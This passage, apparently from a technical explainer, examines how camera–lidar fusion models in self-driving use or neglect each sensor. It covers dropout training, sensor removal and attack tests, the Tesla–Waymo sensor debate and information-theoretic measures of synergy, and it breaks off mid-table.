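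In a car, training the camera's encoder to imitate lidar features through distillation could teach it about shape and position, but not the colour of a traffic light, because lidar features contain no colour information. Distillation thus favours information both sensors capture, and the remaining training has to preserve what only the camera provides.

The stronger remedy, explicit basis reallocation, adds a small network after each encoder that compresses its features into a code and expands them again. A separate discriminator network learns to identify the modality from the code, while the encoders learn to prevent this and still keep the information the main task needs. This raised the score for deaths to 0.938. The score for readmissions rose from 0.735 to 0.760, compared with 0.740 for distillation. Chaudhuri and colleagues also added random noise to the weakest modality during training.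 Existing models did much worse as the noise increased, while models with either remedy were more robust, which fits the theory's emphasis on noise.

Explicit basis reallocation produces codes that are interchangeable by design. When an input is missing, the method fills the gap with the code of the most similar available modality. Across 15 combinations of missing inputs, this scored 0.783, compared with 0.784 for models trained for the remaining inputs and 0.511 for filling the gap with zeros. This robustness is useful, but a code computed from laboratory values cannot contain information found only in the clinical notes.

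The remedy, explicit basis reallocation, may make the fused state less integrated. Chaudhuri and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the modality from a network's weights, then applied it to the fusion layers. Its cross-entropy, a measure of error, fell from 5.66 in the ordinary model to 0.59 with reallocation. They take this to mean that more neurons now belong to a single modality. If so, the model uses more of its inputs but keeps them further apart, which helps prevent neglect of a sensor but works against shared content. The measurement is hard to interpret, though, because a classifier that was undecided between two modalities would score only 0.69.

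### Dropping sensors during training

A more direct remedy is modality dropout, which withholds a sensor at random during training so that the network has to work without it. *UniBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a camera-lidar detector of the same name on nuScenes. The detector builds its camera and lidar bird's-eye-view grids in the same way. Each cell has a learned query that collects features from the camera images and, separately, from the lidar data, whereas BEVFusion uses depth estimates for its camera features.

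UniBEV then takes a weighted average of the two grids. Each of its 256 feature channels has a camera weight and a lidar weight that add up to 1. If a sensor is missing, the other gets the full weight, so the model doesn't have to fill half of its state with zeros. Across all channels, the learned weights total 149.9 for the lidar and 106.1 for the cameras. The weights are the same for every scene, so any interaction has to come from the layers after the fusion step.

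Our two-weight model can succeed at this training without any interaction between the sensors. If the camera and the lidar each learn to produce 1 for a pedestrian, their average is 1, and either sensor alone also gives 1, so the model makes no errors in any of the three conditions. The procedure doesn't prevent interaction, but the simplest successful solution is a pair of interchangeable estimates.

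Wang and colleagues withheld one sensor in half of all training steps and varied which sensor remained. The table gives the resulting mAP scores.

| Sensor kept in single-sensor steps | Tested with both | Tested with lidar only | Tested with cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lidar | 60.8 | 55.9 | 3.0 |
| Each half of the time | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| Always cameras | 63.2 | 45.5 | 36.0 |

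The model can hardly detect anything from images alone if it has had no camera-only training, but it still scores 45.5 from lidar alone without any lidar-only training. Wang and colleagues infer that fusion relies mainly on the more informative sensor, and that the weaker one needs separate training.

The model does use its cameras when the lidar is working, since adding them raises the score from 55.9 to 60.8. This contradicts modality collapse as an explanation for the camera-only score of 3.0. The model can't use the cameras without the lidar, perhaps because the lidar supplies the positions to which the image features refer. Balanced dropout raises the camera-only score by 32 points, but the gain from adding cameras to a working lidar grows only from 4.9 to 6.0 points, so most of the improvement is in camera-only performance. The joint score also rises by 3.4 points, so balanced dropout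 helps fusion somewhat. The experiment doesn't include a model trained without dropout, so it doesn't show how a detector treats its cameras by default.

UniBEV also did better than earlier designs trained with the same dropout scheme. With cameras alone it scored 35.0, compared with 25.9 for MetaBEV, which combines the grids by attention, and 22.6 for a BEVFusion-style model. Both earlier designs place image features on the grid by estimating depth, a step that Gunn and colleagues suspect leads fusion models to underuse their cameras.

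Wang and colleagues' single-sensor models suggest a simpler explanation for much of UniBEV's lead over MetaBEV, which is that its uniform encoders extract better features from the images. A camera-only model with estimated depth scored 28.1, and UniBEV's camera branch trained alone scored 36.9. This 8.8-point gap, present before any fusion, is nearly as large as UniBEV's 9.1-point lead over MetaBEV. Each fused model loses about two points compared with its camera-only counterpart, so there is little sign that the uniform encoders reduce neglect in training.

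A plain average performed practically the same as the learned weights, scoring 64.1 with both sensors and 35.1 with cameras alone. Concatenation scored slightly lower, at 63.8 and 34.4. Sharing queries between the two sensors instead of using separate ones, which should encourage a common format, added only 0.2 points with both sensors.

### TransFuser with and without lidar

As reported earlier, TransFuser scored far above its image-only version on the CARLA leaderboard but almost the same on NAVSIM. Chitta and colleagues' other results show in more detail what the lidar adds.

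On the Longest6 routes, groups of three TransFuser networks had 2.45 collisions with vehicles per kilometre, compared with 3.66 for the image-only version. They also had fewer collisions with stationary structures, 0.07 per kilometre compared with 0.18. Both versions had 0.03 pedestrian collisions per kilometre, and TransFuser ran slightly more red lights, 0.16 per kilometre compared with 0.13. The lidar seems to help most where distance to a solid object matters, and not at all with the colour of a traffic light. This pattern is better evidence that TransFuser uses its lidar than the overall score is.

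Results from single networks are less favourable to TransFuser. In one comparison of networks from the first training run, TransFuser scored 42.5 on Longest6 and the image-only version scored 42.2. On the leaderboard, they scored 50.6 and 42.4 respectively. Scores also vary widely between repeated tests. One trained TransFuser network drove the same routes three times with the lidar safety check always on, and scored 59.5, 44.2 and 44.9. Chitta and colleagues point out that anyone who had tested only this network would have ranked the image-only version higher.

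If TransFuser and the image-only version drive equally well, TransFuser may still be using its lidar. The image-only network may have learned to extract from images what TransFuser gets from lidar. To find out whether TransFuser uses its lidar, researchers have to remove the lidar input after training and see whether the network drives worse.

The extra prediction tasks in TransFuser's training resemble the separate losses in Gradient-Blending. They give each stream something to learn even when the other already supports a good driving decision. Without these tasks, the driving score fell to 44.3, below the weakest of the three standard training runs. The drop shows that the extra tasks help, but it doesn't show which stream would have learned too little without them.

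More recent driving models also show signs of uneven sensor use, but the likely causes differ. The 2025 Zoox detector discussed earlier did slightly better on pedestrians with its camera features switched off. Like the video networks with audio, it was using the extra input and performing worse as a result. The near-identical rear-camera registers in the 2026 model DrivoR may instead be a reasonable way to save resources.

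## Removing, corrupting and contradicting sensors as a test

Researchers can test whether a trained model uses a sensor by changing that sensor's input and seeing what happens to the output. They don't need access to the activations, so they can test even a system whose design is secret, as long as they control its input.

### Off, swapped or in conflict

A removal test switches a sensor off. A swap test replaces the sensor's data with real data from another scene, so that the cameras show the pedestrian beside the van while the lidar points come from a car park. A conflict test changes the sensor's data for only one object, for example by moving the pedestrian's lidar points three metres along the pavement.

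The table shows what each test should do when researchers apply it to the lidar.

| Test | Integrated state | Parallel estimates | Reliance on the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar off | Less precise distances; loses objects that needed both sensors | Same output as the camera's own detector | No change |
| Lidar from another scene | Discounts the lidar because it doesn't fit the images, or makes errors throughout the scene | Lists objects from both scenes, or only chance matches | No change |
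| One object moved in the lidar data | Resolves the conflict using the rest of the scene | Two pedestrians, an average, or the preferred sensor's version | Pedestrian stays where the camera shows her |

A model that relies on the camera would fail under the same changes to the camera images. It would detect nothing, describe the wrong street, or place the pedestrian wherever the images showed her.

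The predictions for an integrated state are the least definite. A model that has only received matching data may fail badly when its lidar data is swapped for data from another street, because it combines its sensors closely. But the swap also changes the output of a model that simply adds a separate term for each of two sensors, so a lower score shows only that the model uses the lidar.

Conflict tests can reveal more because researchers can vary the conditions under which the sensors disagree. A tracker's gate already responds to the distance between two reported positions, but it treats a three-metre gap the same way whether the image shows a clear outline or headlight glare, unless the detectors report a different uncertainty. An integrated state could use the difference in image quality directly.

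### A detector that only adds

Suppose a detector adds a camera term and a lidar term and reports a pedestrian when the total is at least 5. A sensor that is off contributes 0. The two terms do not interact, but the effect of removing a sensor varies widely.

| Pedestrian | Camera term | Lidar term | Both on | Camera off | Lidar off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half hidden by the van | 3 | 3 | 6, detected | 3, missed | 3, missed | 0, missed |
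| In the open road | 6 | 7 | 13, detected | 7, detected | 6, detected | 0, missed |
| In a dark coat at night | 0 | 7 | 7, detected | 7, detected | 0, missed | 0, missed |

Suppose a detector only adds up the evidence from a camera and a lidar. It misses a half-hidden pedestrian if either sensor fails, because each provides only weak evidence, so the miss doesn't show that the detector integrates the two. It still finds a pedestrian in the open road when either sensor is switched off, because the other provides enough evidence on its own. Switching off the camera also makes no difference at night, but only because the camera provides no useful evidence in the dark. To tell whether the camera was useless or the lidar made up for its loss, we also have to switch off the lidar.

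Switching off both sensors provides a baseline. Any correct outputs that remain must come from something else, such as a stored map, earlier frames or the car's own speed. Ego-MLP, the planner without any view of the road, showed that this baseline can be high.

With a third sensor, testers must also remove sensors in combination. If a radar adds another 5 points for the pedestrian in the open road, the detector still finds her after any single failure, and a tester who removes only one sensor at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Three sensors can be on or off in eight combinations. The SUV in the Tempe crash had 20 sensors, and so more than a million combinations, so testers usually have to group sensors by type or position.

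The totals contain more information than the decisions. For the half-hidden pedestrian, removing either sensor lowers the total by 3 points and removing both lowers it by 6, as expected from a sum. Benchmarks rarely report such totals. They report mAP, which depends on ranking and matching finished detections, so even for an additive detector, the loss from removing both sensors may not equal the sum of the losses from removing each one.

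### Blank inputs

The example assumes that a missing camera contributes nothing. In practice, researchers often send the network a black image or an array of zeros, and the network computes features from it as from any other image. If its training included no such images, the camera term could take any value. If the term is −4, the total for the pedestrian in the open road is 7 − 4 = 3, and the detector misses someone it could have found from the lidar alone. We would then wrongly conclude that the detector depends on its camera, although its response to the black image caused the miss.

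A "blank" image can be grey or black. Many networks first subtract an average colour from every image, so an array of zeros after that step represents a uniformly grey picture, while a black picture consists of negative numbers.

*Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that unfamiliar features cause part of the damage. The paper adds a small module that adjusts the fused grid before it reaches an existing detector, and reports gains of 4.4 points of mAP in low light and 1.2 per cent when cameras drop out. Because the module works only on the fused grid, the grid probably still contained useful information in low light that the detector had misread. The much smaller gain for missing cameras suggests that most of that loss comes from information missing from the grid, or at least that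 this module cannot repair it.

Training with missing sensors makes blank inputs familiar to the model, but it also changes how well the model performs with a single sensor, as UniBEV's results showed. We can therefore conclude little from a removal result unless we know how the researchers trained the model.

Swapping one sensor's data for real data from another scene avoids blank inputs, but the combination of inputs is still unfamiliar. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) in effect ran a control for this test. They replaced the front camera's images in 30 nuScenes frames with their own photographs of people crossing a road in similar positions, and kept the original lidar data and other camera views. The average detection score for three pedestrians was 0.673 with the original images and 0.672 with the new ones, so replacing the images evidently does no harm when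 their geometry matches the lidar data. A full swap test would also use photographs in which the people stand somewhere else.

A milder kind of swap combines camera and lidar data from different moments in the same street. *MambaFusion* (2025) includes this test, along with tests that remove the front camera or keep only that camera. It reports that its detector did particularly well with unsynchronised data, and attributes this to the detector's global view of the scene. But parked cars and buildings still match after a short delay, and a detector that gives the late sensor little weight would also do well.

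### Benchmarks of failing sensors

Real sensors often deliver poor data before they fail completely. *SARFusion* (2026) lists bad weather, motion blur, misalignment, missing cameras, lost lidar beams and incomplete laser echoes among the conditions that can severely degrade fusion detectors. Several benchmarks reproduce such faults in recorded data. According to *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026), nuScenes-R focuses on structured camera and lidar failures, while MultiCorrupt covers ten types of degradation and shows that robustness depends strongly on how a model fuses sensor data.

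Results from these benchmarks are hard to compare because, as *Repair Before You Fuse* points out, the benchmarks differ in how they create each fault, how severe they make it, which trained models they use and how they calculate scores. The paper therefore treats published results as context and bases its claims on its own runs of detectors under the same conditions.

*MambaFusion* (2026), which describes a different detector with the same name, gives some of the clearest figures for losing a whole sensor. The researchers switched off one sensor at random during training, with the probability set to 0.15. In testing, the detector kept 85.2 per cent of its mAP without cameras and 67.3 per cent without lidar. It kept 87.9 per cent of its NDS, which also measures box accuracy, without cameras and 79.7 per cent without lidar.

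If these mAP figures were simple counts of detected objects, and removing a sensor only lost objects, the detector could find at least 85.2 + 67.3 − 100 = 52.5 per cent of the objects with either sensor alone. This calculation is rough, because mAP also depends on false alarms and confidence, but it shows how much the two sensors can cover for each other. Two separate detectors with a merged output could produce the same figures. The paper also says that the detector preserves essential safety margins, but a detection score cannot establish this.

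*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) tested partly degraded sensors. It blocked up to 90 per cent of the lidar data while keeping the camera images clean, and separately degraded the images while keeping the lidar clean. Clean lidar largely made up for poor images. Unlike switching a sensor off, increasing the damage gradually can show the level at which the model starts to fail, because performance may drop suddenly there. But the remaining sensor can also make up for the damage in a purely additive model.

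*SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that bird's-eye-view fusion gets much worse when camera or lidar data are missing or corrupted, and that a new fusion module improves BEVFusion's results on MultiCorrupt. Other remedies keep the sensors more separate. *SARFusion* argues for less rigid dependence between them, and its detector chooses a camera branch, a lidar branch or a fusion branch for each possible object. If the camera fails, the detector can switch to the lidar branch with little loss in performance. The choice can involve interaction between the sensors because it depends on the state of the scene, but the detector then processes that object much as a lidar-only model would. Good backups can therefore produce a high score in a removal test.

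### False data from one sensor

An attack on one sensor can do more damage than removing it, even when nothing is integrated, because a manipulated sensor provides false evidence rather than none. In the additive example, switching off the camera leaves 7 points for the pedestrian in the open road. If someone instead alters the image so that the camera term becomes −5, the total is 2 and the detector misses her, although her lidar data haven't changed.

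#### Early and late fusion

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared four versions of one detector on 202 test images and their lidar data from Waymo's public dataset. Two versions used a single sensor. The early-fusion version stacked the image and a lidar depth map into one input. The "late-fusion" version, which we would call mid-level fusion, extracted features from each sensor separately and joined them before the final detection layers. On unaltered data, early fusion scored 0.361 mAP and late fusion 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for lidar alone.

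The fusion versions also generally withstood attacks on one sensor better than the single-sensor versions did. Early fusion was clearly better than late fusion only when the attack could change the whole image. When the attack could change only the parts of the image that showed cars, or only the lidar data, the two performed almost equally well.

Other tasks have given the opposite result. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) found early fusion notably less robust than late fusion, both in recognising actions from several video frames and in models that combine video, audio and text. It suggests that early mixing lets the attacked input affect how the network processes the clean ones. In its video test, the late-fusion network processed each frame separately and averaged the outputs, so the two studies use "late fusion" for very different designs,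 and neither finding supports a general rule.

#### Hardening one sensor weakens the other

Wang and colleagues then tried to harden the detectors by including attacked examples in their training. Training with altered images made the detectors much more vulnerable to attacks on the lidar. It also lowered the early-fusion version's score on unaltered data from 0.361 to 0.200, which was worse than either single-sensor version had scored before hardening. Training with altered lidar data made the detectors more vulnerable to attacks on the camera, but the effect was milder. Early fusion still scored 0.301 on unaltered data, or 0.338 if the attacks in training had altered only the lidar points on cars.

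This side effect could not occur between two separately trained detectors. It shows that the sensors share part of the network, but not that they interact. In our additive detector, hardening might make the network give the image less weight, which would reduce the camera term for the pedestrian in the open road from 6 to 2. The total would still be 9, enough to detect her. But an attack that takes 5 points off the lidar term would now leave a total of 4, compared with 8 before hardening.

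General damage to the detector may also explain part of the result. Wang and colleagues found that hardened networks tended to draw overly large boxes around cars, which they describe as a form of overfitting to the attack. The effect was also smaller on KITTI, another driving dataset, where early fusion's score on unaltered data fell by 14 per cent after camera hardening, from 0.478 to 0.411, compared with 45 per cent on the Waymo data. Hardening both sensors together avoided some of these problems but improved robustness only slightly.

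#### When only the images change

Cheng and colleagues altered only the camera images given to six camera-lidar detectors and to BEVFormer, which does not use lidar. They used 375 frames from nuScenes. In one test, they changed part of the background, such as the road surface, and measured mAP for the objects in the scene. In another, they changed the appearance of a single object and measured the detector's confidence in it.

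| Detector | mAP before | mAP after background change | Object's score before | Object's score after its own change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
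| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The fall from 0.824 to 0.353 is for BEVFusion-PKU alone, though the abstract doesn't name the detector. BEVFusion-MIT, the model by Liu and colleagues described earlier, also lost more than a third of its score, and its average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.989 to 0.337. Changes to the background had almost no effect on the other four fusion detectors.

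All six detectors were vulnerable when the change was on the object itself. The average score for that object fell from 0.728 to 0.156, even though the lidar still recorded it. The detectors therefore use their cameras rather than relying on lidar alone. They also don't simply run a separate detector for each sensor and report whatever either one finds, because the lidar's detector would have kept the object on the list.

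The results also provide some evidence about binding. When the researchers changed one object, the average mAP for the other objects stayed almost the same (0.954 before and 0.955 after), so the altered camera features affected the right object and little else. In the two BEVFusion models, however, changes to the road also suppressed detections of nearby objects. This may be because camera features were misplaced on the models' bird's-eye-view grids or spread across them, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

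Researchers found these worst cases by searching for changes that would make each detector fail. These cases show how much influence the camera can have, but they don't measure its influence on an ordinary drive. The altered images, like black images, don't resemble anything in normal training data.

### Tesla, Waymo and the question of which sensor wins

Tesla and Waymo also have a public dispute that centres on disagreement between sensors. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar.

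Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued against combining sensors in August 2025, after Uber's chief executive had said he favoured it. "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention," Musk wrote in a post quoted by Electrek (2025), and he asked which sensor wins when they disagree. Teslarati reports that he also claimed safety improved once Tesla concentrated on vision. In January 2026, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, added that cameras already capture enough information and that the difficulty is extracting it, according to New India Abroad.

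Musk also cited Waymo's supposed inability to drive on highways as evidence. Futurism noted at the time that Waymo had been testing on them since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel. By February 2026, Waymo (2026) was reporting fully autonomous driving on a growing network of freeways.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls several types of sensor "indispensable", because they back one another up and each has strengths the others lack. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that people drive using only their eyes (TechRadar, *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*), but argues that a system meant to be far safer than a person needs more. In a talk quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he said that with weak sensing the safety curve flattens "way too early".

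A fused system can take an object's distance from the lidar and its class from the camera, or slow down because the two disagree. In his question, Musk assumes instead that one sensor must override the other, as in a tracker that gives certain sensors priority. Removing the lidar ends the disagreement but does not correct any camera errors. If the camera misses the pedestrian and the lidar would have detected her, a camera-only car has no information about her.

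Even so, an extra sensor can make a system worse. Some video networks lost accuracy when they received audio, and the Zoox detector found pedestrians slightly better without its camera features. Waymo's list of lessons doesn't cover what its cars do when sensors contradict each other, so it doesn't answer Musk's question.

Records of disagreements between sensors, with a later check of which sensor was right, would help to show whether an extra sensor reduces errors. Suppose a car with cameras and lidar records 1,000 disagreements about whether something is in its path, and the lidar is right in 700. The cameras alone would have been wrong 700 times. A fused system that chose between the sensors at random would be wrong about 500 times, and a good one far less often. But if the extra sensor is a crude radar that is right in only 100 cases, the fused system has to resolve more than 900 correctly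 to beat the cameras. Musk could therefore be right about the radar that Tesla removed and wrong about Waymo's lidar. The comparison would also have to weight errors by severity, since missing a pedestrian is much worse than braking for something that isn't there.

The public evidence falls well short of this. Musk gave no crash rates for comparable cars and roads to support his claim of better safety. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* summarizes a *Washington Post* investigation in which nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts described more crashes and near misses after Tesla dropped radar. Their accounts are a reason to doubt Musk's claim, but they don't measure the effect of removing radar either.

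Waymo's total of 200 million miles shows that its whole system can operate at scale, but not how much each sensor contributes. Its cars also use detailed maps, and a separate safety system checks their planned paths. Comparing Waymo's crash rate with Tesla's would include the effects of differences in these features and in routes, weather and human supervision.

A fair removal test would use the same cars and roads and retrain the software for each set of sensors, because a network trained with lidar would be at a disadvantage when using cameras alone. It would compare collisions and needless braking, including at night and in fog. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo made such a comparison while training its models and found visibility far better with all three types of sensor than with one or more removed. Waymo could publish the figures and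 say whether it retrained the models each time. Tesla could release crash rates by software version and road type from before and after May 2021, when it announced that new cars would no longer have radar.

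## Measuring how strongly sensors interact

When a car loses its lidar, it loses the information that only the lidar provides, and also any information that comes only from combining lidar and camera data. Removal tests measure these two losses together. Partial information decomposition, a method from information theory, is designed to separate them.

### Redundancy, unique information and synergy

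Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. Let X₁ and X₂ be the readings of two sensors and Y the target, such as whether a pedestrian is beside the van. The decomposition divides the information that both readings together provide about Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Redundancy, R, is information that either sensor provides by itself. Unique information, U₁ or U₂, is provided only by sensor 1 or sensor 2, respectively. Synergy, S, is information available only by combining the two. Sensor 1 alone therefore provides I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁, and sensor 2 alone provides I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂. Losing sensor 1 removes U₁ + S.

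Suppose the camera and the lidar each output one bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table gives the decomposition in bits for three targets.

| Target | Both sensors | Either sensor alone | R | Each U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical inputs: Y is the bit that both report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or: Y is 1 if the bits differ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND: Y is 1 if both bits are 1 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 to 0.311 | 0.311 − R | 0.189 + R |

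The lidar adds no information when its input is identical to the camera's. When the answer is the exclusive-or of one camera bit and one lidar bit, the camera's bit alone leaves both answers equally likely, so all the information comes from combining the two bits.

For AND, Y is 1 a quarter of the time, which gives an uncertainty of 0.811 bits. If the camera's bit is 0, Y is 0. If it is 1, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, so the camera alone provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. But we have only three equations for four unknowns, so the split depends on how we define redundancy.

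*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014. The definition keeps each sensor's relationship to the target but pairs the sensors' readings differently, so that together they provide as little information about the target as possible. The synergy is the information lost by changing the pairing. For AND, the least informative pairing makes the two bits always agree. The lidar's bit then adds nothing to the camera's, and the joint information falls from 0.811 to 0.311 bits. The synergy is therefore 0.5 bits, the redundancy is 0.311 bits, and neither sensor has unique information.

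That result is debatable because the two bits are independent, so it seems odd to call everything they provide shared. *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017) argues that two inputs can have the same relationship to the target and still each provide something unique. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) puts that paper's measure 26 per cent of the way along the possible range for AND, or about 0.08 bits of redundancy and 0.27 bits of synergy. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) gives 0.189 bits of synergy and treats 0.5 as an overestimate.

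Comparing synergy values between datasets is safer than relying on the absolute values. *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure* (2020) applied four of the definitions of synergy to randomly generated cases, and the values from every pair of definitions had a correlation above 0.94.

### Synergy in the data and synergy in the model

Synergy in the data depends only on the sensors' readings and the correct answers. Researchers measure learned synergy, the synergy in a trained model, by replacing the correct answers with the model's predictions. The two can differ widely. For example, if the correct answer is the AND of the camera's and lidar's bits, the data contain synergy, but a model that copies the camera's bit has learned none.

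Both measurements require the probability of every combination of readings and answers. Liang and colleagues built two estimators. The first sorts the readings into a limited number of groups, counts the combinations and solves for the least informative pairing. The second is for images and other data with too many possible values to count. It trains neural networks to approximate that pairing from small batches.

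Both estimators gave the right values for AND and exclusive-or. They did much worse on a synthetic dataset in which the answer depended entirely on combining the inputs. Synergy was correctly the largest part of both estimates, but its values were only 0.14 and 0.15 bits, when the true value was about 0.56. The estimates of redundancy were 0.07 and 0.11 bits, when the true value was zero.

People can provide a rough check. In *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to predict the answer from each modality alone and from both together, and to rate redundancy, uniqueness and synergy directly. This works for detecting sarcasm or answering questions about pictures, but few people can judge what a lidar point cloud adds to an image.

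The estimates for real datasets mostly fit expectations. Synergy made up 75 per cent of the information in VQA 2.0, a collection of questions about images, where answering usually requires both the question and the image. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the images provided 1.79 bits of unique information about the puck's position, and models built to capture interactions did no better than single-modality ones. None of the datasets contained driving data. If camera and lidar data contain little synergy for detecting cars, a detector can score well without learning to combine them, and this would not be a fault.

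A more serious weakness of learned synergy as a test of integration is that it describes the model's output, where a threshold can make a plain sum look like interaction. A detector that adds one bit from the camera to one bit from the lidar and reports a pedestrian when the total is 2 would score 0.5 bits of synergy under the 2014 definition, because its output is the AND of the two bits.

### Which fusion methods learn synergy

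Liang and colleagues trained ten kinds of fusion model and decomposed their predictions. The table shows average scores for five of them. Tensor fusion multiplies every feature of one input by every feature of the other. The last column shows synergy as a share of the total of the other three columns.

| Fusion method | Redundancy | Unique | Synergy | Synergy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor fusion | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 24% |
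| Multimodal transformer | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 25% |
| Multiplicative interactions | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 24% |
| Early fusion | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 17% |
| Additive | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Average of all ten | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 21% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that synergy is the hardest part to capture. Tensor fusion has the highest synergy score, but it also scores highest on redundancy and nearly highest on unique information. Synergy makes up no larger a share of what it learned than it does for multiplicative interactions, which have a synergy score of only 0.12. Additive fusion is low on both synergy score and share. Its score of 0.09 may come from the output effect described above or from estimation error, since one of the estimators gave 0.05 bits of synergy for datasets that had none.

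The researchers also removed one modality at a time. The resulting loss of performance correlated with the unique information the model took from the missing modality (0.8). Where that unique information was close to zero, the loss still correlated with synergy (0.73) but not with redundancy (0.01). These results fit the formula U₁ + S for the performance lost when a sensor is removed.

#### Linear fusion and contrastive learning

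An experiment in contrastive learning shows the limits of linear fusion more clearly. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels by rewarding similar codes for two altered versions of the same example. In *What to Align in Multimodal Contrastive Learning?*, Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues (2024) used pairs of pictures of coloured, textured shapes. Their synergy task was to decide whether the texture in one picture matched the colour in the other according to a fixed list of pairings, such as stripes with red and dots with green.

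With attention-based fusion, a linear classifier reading the network's code could tell whether a texture and colour matched with 71.9 per cent accuracy. With only linear layers for fusion, its accuracy was 50.0 per cent, which is chance. Its accuracy on the shape that both pictures shared hardly changed, from 99.9 to 99.7 per cent. Linear layers can only add a score for the texture to a score for the colour, so if all textures and colours are equally common, the average total is the same for matched and mismatched pairs.

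Non-linear fusion was not enough either, as the attention-based version also dropped to 50.0 per cent when Dufumier and colleagues stopped randomly cropping the pictures of one modality during training. *SynIB* (2026) describes another training failure. In its synthetic data, 10 per cent of the examples required an exclusive-or of the two inputs. An ordinary network memorised these examples, so its error on them fell during training but rose on new ones. A modified training objective closed this gap and brought accuracy on new synergistic examples to 88.6 per cent.

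#### Building the decomposition into the network

*Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the decomposition to design a network called DMIL. DMIL splits each encoder's features into a part that predicts the answer by itself and a remainder. It then divides the predictive parts into shared and unique components, and fuses the remainders into a synergy component. Each component produces its own prediction, and a gate weights these predictions separately for each example.

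Their synergy score is the percentage of examples that the full model gets right and both single-modality models get wrong. On VQA 2.0, it was 0.00 for an ensemble that combines the outputs of separately trained models, 9.48 for ordinary joint training and 11.44 for DMIL. Accuracy rose in the same order, from 58.0 to 67.7 to 70.1 per cent. On emotion recognition from faces and voices, the ensemble was more accurate than joint training (74.9 per cent against 72.6), and DMIL reached 77.0. Yang and colleagues explain that joint training can let one modality dominate and leave redundant information unused, much like the shared-loss problem described earlier.

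This score is easier to compute than synergy in bits, but it also counts plain addition as synergy. The additive detector in the previous section found the half-hidden pedestrian only when it had both sensors' three points, so that example would count as synergistic. DMIL's split also works better for exclusive-or than for AND. Neither bit of an exclusive-or predicts anything alone, so both belong in the remainders, but a bit of an AND is useful alone and also needed for the combination, so it can't be cleanly assigned to either part.

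### Splitting the variance of a feature

Variance decomposition, also known as analysis of variance or ANOVA, works directly on activations, so an output threshold cannot mislead it. Let z(c, l) be the value of an internal feature for camera image c and lidar reading l. We can write it as

z(c, l) = m + A(c) + B(l) + AB(c, l)

where m is the average over all combinations. A(c) is the difference between m and the average for image c, taken over all lidar readings, and B(l) is the same for the lidar. AB(c, l) is whatever the separate effects leave unexplained. If we pair every image with every lidar reading equally often, the variances add up:

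Var(z) = V_camera + V_lidar + V_interaction

A feature that is 1 only when both bits are 1 has an average of 0.25. The average is 0 when the camera's bit is 0 and 0.5 when it is 1, so A is −0.25 or +0.25 and V_camera is 0.0625. V_lidar is the same. The total variance is 0.1875, which leaves 0.0625, or one third, for the interaction. The interaction share would be zero for a plain sum and 100 per cent for exclusive-or. V_interaction equals I²/16 for two fair bits, where I is the interaction quantity from the section on fusion layers.

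The method needs combinations that never occur on a road, such as an image of an empty pavement with lidar points from a pedestrian. As in a swap test, part of the measured effect may be the network's reaction to unfamiliar input.

### Inside a single-camera planner

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied variance decomposition to a driving planner. The planner has only a front camera, so the study tests how an image combines with the route intent (straight, left or right) and the car's motion over the past four seconds, not how several sensors combine.

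The intent and past motion set the starting values of a single vector, which then collects image features through four attention layers. The planner uses the result to generate 50 possible paths and chooses one. On Waymo's public dataset for end-to-end driving, the chosen path averaged 1.40 metres from the recorded one over five seconds, compared with 1.49 for DrivoR and 1.50 for a version of TransFuser.

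The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the final vector as 384 features. They then ran the planner on each of 9,000 images with every combination of the three intents and two standard histories, one of a stopped car and one of a car moving steadily at about 21 km/h. This gave 54,000 sets of features, whose variance they divided as follows.

| Source | Share of feature variance |
|---|---|
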